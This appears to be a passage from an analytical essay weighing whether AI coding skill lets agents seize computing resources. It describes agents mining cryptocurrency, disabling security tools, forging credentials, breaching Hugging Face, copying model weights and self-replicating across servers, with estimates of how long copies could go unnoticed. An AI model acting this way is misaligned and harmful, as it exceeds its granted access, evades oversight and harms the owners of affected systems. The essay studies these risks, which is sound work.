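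*Let It Flow* (2025) introduces ROME, an open model that Alibaba researchers trained on programming and tool use. Alibaba's firewall reported that the training servers were trying to reach parts of the internal network and sending traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn digital money. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the alerts kept recurring at times when the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself, though none of its tasks asked for it or required it. It had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for training and, in one instance, opened a connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer.

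This is the only case here in which an agent used computing power for something unrelated to its task, so it matters to the worry about AI taking resources, but it is also the least documented. The team gives no amounts, dates or description of the tasks, and does not say who would have received the money. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) retells the case but adds no evidence. The researchers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but it is hard to see how mining would have helped a model get better marks for programming. The agent may instead have repeated commands from its training text, or run something hidden in one of the many public projects the team used to build its exercises. The published account does not rule out either.

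Even if the account is accurate, ROME needed only ordinary programming to mine cryptocurrency, because the servers were already running its code. Its attempts to reach the internal network are better evidence of hacking, but the team does not say whether the attempts succeeded.

Irregular built a fictional company called MegaCorp, where AI agents did routine jobs such as researching documents and maintaining backups. According to Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, agents found vulnerabilities, gave themselves extra privileges, switched off security tools and copied out data while doing these jobs. Irregular says nobody asked them to. Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability’* reports that in one test, agents that had to write LinkedIn posts from a company database got round its protections and published passwords. Others forged credentials or pressed fellow agents to skip safety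 checks.

The agents' instructions may have encouraged some of this. AI Productivity's *AI Agents Leaked Passwords and Disabled Antivirus Without Being Asked To* reports that Irregular told them to "creatively work around any obstacles". A human employee would probably not take that as permission to forge a password, but an agent trained to put finishing its task above almost everything else might. Companies do give agents vague instructions like this, so the tests are not unrealistic. Irregular wanted to learn whether agents could decide on their own to attack, and its experiments show that they can. The experiments did not measure how often agents do so in real offices.

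There is less evidence of agents turning to hacking during ordinary work than during hacking tests, and the harm was smaller. The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI's review of its own training, one short account from Alibaba and a set of staged experiments. But the behaviour in OpenAI's training may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. The research model behind most of that attack was in training while other agents were leaving messages in the package service and using it to reach the internet. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack, and that rewards had strengthened the habit of sharing information through improvised channels. The model therefore probably learned on ordinary tasks some of what it later did on a hacking test. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty exercises, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to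 ensure that every one can be solved as intended.

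## How far does the link support the case that a useful AI could seize resources?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they lost most of what they took within days. An older worry concerns an AI that takes computing power, money or access and keeps them, because these things help with almost any goal. The overlap between coding and hacking matters to that worry because it could make the means easy to come by. The argument runs as follows:

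1. Companies will build AI that is very good at software, because customers pay for it.
2. An AI that is very good at software will also be able to hack.
3. An AI that can hack can get computing power, credentials and money that nobody gave it, and can run copies of itself on other people's machines.
4. Therefore the means of gaining power come with a product that everyone wants, and safety has to rest on the AI's aims and on the circumstances in which people put it.

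The premises are about what an AI could do, and none of them implies that any AI would try.

### Where the argument comes from

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the wider worry into six claims: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would affect the world; (2) they will have strong incentives to build it; (3) building such an AI that never seeks power in unintended ways will be much harder than building one that does but still looks attractive to use; (4) some of these systems will seek power and do enormous damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth; (5) together they will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put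 the chance that all six are true at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% a year later.

The link between coding and hacking supports the first two steps, since one system could be both a popular product and a capable hacker. It does not support the claim that the system would seek power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, and that some capable, misaligned ones will seek power to achieve their goals. An AI could be very good at hacking without either being true of it.

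The link does more to undermine one of the remedies Carlsmith considers. He says developers can try to control an AI's objectives, capabilities or circumstances, and they could control its capabilities by building specialists. An AI skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, seems to him much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. A weaker AI would also find it harder to get and keep power, which gives it more reason to cooperate with people.

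A company that sells a programming agent can't easily do the same, because hacking is close to the job its customers are paying for. It can still leave out persuasion or military strategy. It may also be able to hold back some of the skill of turning flaws into exploits. Claude Opus 5 is worse at this than Mythos 5, although the two program about equally well. But the company can't expect to sell an agent that programs very well and is very bad at finding flaws. Even Carlsmith's cancer researcher would probably write much of its own analysis software today.

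Carlsmith already doubted that limits on capability would last, because general systems are often more useful than a collection of specialists and developers have strong incentives to keep making their best systems more capable. He also points out that even a specialized system can be dangerous if it specializes in breaking into computers and copying itself.

The argument concludes that people's safety depends on an AI's aims and circumstances, and hacking skill also weakens control over the circumstances. Carlsmith compares an AI to a contractor called Bob, whom he can safely hire without fully trusting him, because Bob has no access to the company's bank account and would probably get caught if he stole. If Bob were better at hacking, he might get into the account without his employer knowing. Most of the barriers around an AI are software, and OpenAI's agents got past one when they reached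 the internet through flaws in the service that supplied their packages.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as very capable at software engineering and security, "which makes it more capable at working around restrictions". Anthropic considered it the company's best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour best matched what the company intended, but still rated its overall risk as very low but higher than that of earlier models.

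### Ability, inclination and opportunity

Anthropic's two judgements fit together because an AI seizes resources only if it is able to, tries to, and isn't stopped:

P(seizes resources) = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(not stopped, if able and trying)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model has a 50% chance of being able to seize resources, a 0.2% chance of trying, and a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 1 in 10,000. A newer model is better behaved, so it is half as likely to try, but it has a 90% chance of being able to and a 30% chance of getting past the safeguards. Its overall chance is 2.7 in 10,000, nearly three times as high.

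The link between coding and hacking raises the first factor and, as Bob's case shows, the last. It may also affect the middle one. Carlsmith notes that if Bob learns to hack into bank accounts, he becomes more likely to consider plans that involve it. But if the chance of trying is close to zero, the product stays small however good the AI is at hacking.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies a similar division, which it calls means, motive and opportunity, to the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start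 small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against attempts to find and remove them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months.

The word "plausibly" covers a wide range of likelihoods, and METR did not claim to have found a rogue deployment. Each company could withdraw without anyone knowing and could remove private information about itself from the published version. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its assessment. If these conditions biased the result, they probably made it too mild.

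The evidence on whether models are inclined to copy themselves is mixed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. Models have made attempts in staged situations. In one 2025 experiment, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and their work put them under pressure. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, then gave it a chance to copy out its own parameters. It did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

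Anthropic looked for causes of such behaviour in its training. An early version of Mythos Preview read the details of each training exercise and scored, out of 100, how far the exercise might reward gaining power or pursuing broad goals in the real world. No exercise scored above 18, and staff found nothing worrying among those that scored above 5. This is some reassurance, though the model was scoring exercises used to train it, and Anthropic admits that its ordinary checks missed some faulty exercises.

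Anthropic thinks that if Mythos Preview ever tried to copy itself to an outside server, it would most likely do so as an extreme way to get around an obstacle in a long task. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description better than a plan to gain power. So an AI can take resources that aren't its own while pursuing an ordinary goal, though nobody has yet documented an AI that set out to keep them.

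### From a break-in to a working copy

An AI that hacks into a machine gains access to it, but not necessarily a lasting supply of computing power. AISI has measured several of the steps in between with RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. These include obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, installing the model there, and keeping access to that computing power. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

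Models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as passing the identity checks that banks require or buying computing power from a cloud company, but they struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access. AISI thought the models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing.

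Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together in 2026. They gave an agent one prompt telling it to break into a named server, find login details there, and copy over a language model and the software to run it. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The Claude models had no access to their own parameters, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B, an open model whose files take up about 119 gigabytes. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself. The table leaves out attempts in which the model refused.

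| Model | Attempts | Gained full control of the server | Copied the model's files | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 |

Opus 4 broke in every time but almost always failed afterwards. Nearly all the progress since then was in moving very large files, installing the software that runs a model, and getting the model to respond, which are everyday tasks for an engineer who looks after servers. On easy targets like these, an AI that had broken in needed ordinary software skills to make a copy. This supports the argument that a useful AI could seize resources, even if coding skill doesn't make an AI a better hacker.

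The targets were very easy, however. Each was a small web application with no defences and one simple flaw, which exposed login details for the whole machine. Real web applications rarely expose these, so an attacker would normally need further steps. The agents also knew which machine to attack, and every machine had the specialised chips that a language model needs, which few machines on the open internet have.

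Copies could make further copies. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. They describe only one such run, which shows that a chain of copies is possible but not how often one would succeed. In the laboratory version, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 19% of attempts on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. With one attempt at each, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

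A real outbreak would not have to rely on a single line of copies. Like a disease, it grows if each copy produces more than one new copy on average before someone removes it:

*R* = *k* × *p* > 1

Here *k* is the number of suitable machines a copy can find and attack in that time, and *p* is its chance of success on each. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, a copy would need at least four such machines. At 6%, it would need at least 17. Air and colleagues did not measure *k*. They think the main obstacle would probably be finding reachable machines with the right chips and flaws the model can exploit.

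Opus 4.6's much higher success rate would not carry over to later copies, because it installed a weaker model. To spread at its own level of skill, it would have to steal its own parameters, which Anthropic guards, and find much more powerful machines to run them on.

Companies have made replication less important in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once included it among the thresholds for requiring stronger safeguards, downgraded it in 2024, and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

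### How much could an AI hold before anyone noticed?

The machines used in the chain cost about $1 to $2 an hour to rent. Air and colleagues cite a security company's estimate that the median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intruder. At 54 minutes per copy, an AI could reach nearly 270 machines in that time if each copy made one more and none failed. It would have held the machines for five days on average, and renting them for that long would cost roughly $32,000 to $64,000. That is two or three times what Carlini and colleagues spent searching OpenBSD for flaws.

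Branching would increase the total quickly, but it would also use up suitable targets and attract attention. The calculation also favors the AI by assuming that no attempt fails and that no owner notices somebody else is using an expensive machine. Even a hundred times as much computing power would be worth a few million dollars, far below the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's argument. An AI would have to turn the stolen computing power into something else, such as money or better models, to gain power over people.

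The attack on Hugging Face is the best real-world evidence about detection. The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and Hugging Face had shut them out by the Monday. OpenAI took longer, connecting its agents to the attack nine days after it began. Willison, a programmer who reconstructed the timeline, says OpenAI found out by asking Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that had already been cancelled.

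The agents made little effort to avoid detection, and a more careful intruder might have lasted longer. But as far as anyone has reported, the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them all by switching them off. A developer could not do that to an AI running on stolen machines.

The largest supply of suitable computing power is inside the AI companies, where the models already run. Anthropic says that its chips are extremely valuable and that many of its staff could notice unapproved use, but it considers this only a weak safeguard against a lasting rogue deployment. It thinks Mythos Preview might start such a deployment for a mundane reason, such as getting around a limit on its speed, but sees no evidence that the model would then use it to do harm.

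Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview would have to take several very suspicious steps to escape to an outside server, and that surviving there would require long, complex work near or beyond the model's limits. The company also suggests that catching the model in the act might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it, because everyone would learn from the attempt. Whether that holds for stronger models is much less clear.

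### If the AI already has access

A coding agent inside a company may not need to hack. It has files, passwords and a shell, and the company pays for the computers it runs on. Alibaba's ROME mined cryptocurrency without needing to hack anything. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview for research, model training and security work, and says the model has the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company considered. Limits on the model's access are therefore not enough to rule out any of those actions.

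This is a good objection to the idea that hacking is what makes a coding agent dangerous, but the argument's conclusion still holds, because the access that makes the product useful would also give it the means to take resources. Withholding the product from the public wouldn't help, because the company's own staff would still use it. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to its employees before anyone else.

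Hacking lets a model go beyond the access that people chose to give it. Mythos Preview, for example, has no permission to change who can access what at Anthropic. Limiting permissions like this reduces the danger from a model that can't hack, but a model that can hack could get past the limits if the software enforcing them has flaws. Hacking skill therefore adds more danger when a company has carefully restricted its agents than when they already have broad access.

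### Will defenders gain more?

An AI that is good at finding software flaws could also repair them, leaving fewer for any AI to exploit. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run, because they can find and fix flaws before releasing new code. They say attackers could have the advantage in the short run if AI companies release their models carelessly. They expect the transition to be difficult either way.

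Their own figures show why it could be difficult. As of April 2026, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Finding flaws had become much faster, but people still had to check the reports, write to the maintainers and wait for repairs. Everyone who uses the software then has to install the repair, and an attacker only needs to find one machine whose owner hasn't.

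Defenders also need access to good models. Willison (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the attack is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. OpenAI's agents ran without filters, while Hugging Face's chief executive complained that models had refused to help during an incident. Marcus notes in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that open models from China helped Hugging Face respond. He finds the overall effect hard to judge because attackers could use similar models with their safeguards removed.

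Some break-ins have little to do with flaws in code. The attack on Hugging Face used credentials that people had left in public, and better patches will not stop people from exposing credentials. An AI could search for exposed credentials and cancel them, but only if their owners let it.

The long-run case is also weaker when the intruder is the AI itself, because a company that relies on AI to secure its software may also need to guard against that AI. Anthropic considered whether Mythos Preview could plant weaknesses in the company's code that later models would find easily but people would not. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it had seen no sign that the model had such an aim, and because both people and programs review the code. A company could also have a different model check the code, though models with similar training may share the same faults.

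If Carlini and colleagues are right about the long run, the premise that hacking yields resources becomes weaker, because well-patched software would give even a very skilled AI little to exploit. But that depends on people installing patches and protecting their passwords, which has been a problem for as long as networks have existed. For the next few years, either attackers or defenders could easily have the advantage.

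### Agents that were given a goal

Marcus finds the attack less frightening than an AI trying to take control of the world, because OpenAI's agents had instructions and were trying to cheat on a test, rather than pursuing a goal they had invented. He also points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have prevented the attack. But he still calls it a wake-up call and wants AI companies to slow down or pause.

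His point about goals is correct, but the worry about power doesn't require an AI to invent its own goal. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for pursuing almost any objective, so an AI may seek it as a means. The agents collected credentials and took control of other people's servers while pursuing a narrow objective, which is a small example of the behaviour Carlsmith describes.

A narrow goal affects how long an AI would keep the resources it takes. An agent that needs a server to pass a test has no reason to keep it afterwards. Carlsmith observes that AI with short-term objectives is more likely to give up power when it no longer needs it, while AI with long-term objectives has more reason to wait, hide and accumulate power. Marcus's objection therefore weakens the claim that an AI would keep the resources it took, at least for agents that do short tasks. The objection will apply less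 as companies give agents longer projects, which Carlsmith expects because people want help with factories, companies and scientific research that run for years.

The missing safeguards are a reason not to treat the attack as typical of the products people use every day. They don't weaken the argument, though, because its conclusion is that safety has to rest partly on the AI's circumstances, and safeguards are part of those.

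### Real targets have defenders

Nearly all the evidence about copying and spreading comes from targets that nobody was defending, so it doesn't show how well an AI could keep machines whose owners were trying to remove it. METR's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust suggests that this gap matters. An attacker has the advantage when looking for a way in, but the owner has it afterwards, because the intruder must avoid notice every day and the owner needs to notice only once.

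Most people who raise this objection are talking about today's models, and it is a strong point about timing. But success at Air and colleagues' task rose from 6% to 81% in three releases of Claude Opus. Two of the weaknesses that AISI reported in 2025 were installing a model and keeping access to it. Air and colleagues' results suggest that models have largely overcome the first on simple targets, but their experiment didn't test the second. We also don't know how quickly models are getting better at staying hidden, so we can't assume that this skill will improve at the same rate.

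Defenders will improve as well, partly by using the same models. A self-copying AI has to move large files, put expensive chips under load and contact other machines, all of which leaves traces. Air and colleagues warn that these traces are hard to tell from normal work at organisations that run AI, and those organisations are also the ones with suitable machines. If detection improves as fast as AIs' ability to hide, brief thefts could become common while lasting ones stay rare, which would limit how much an AI could ever hold.
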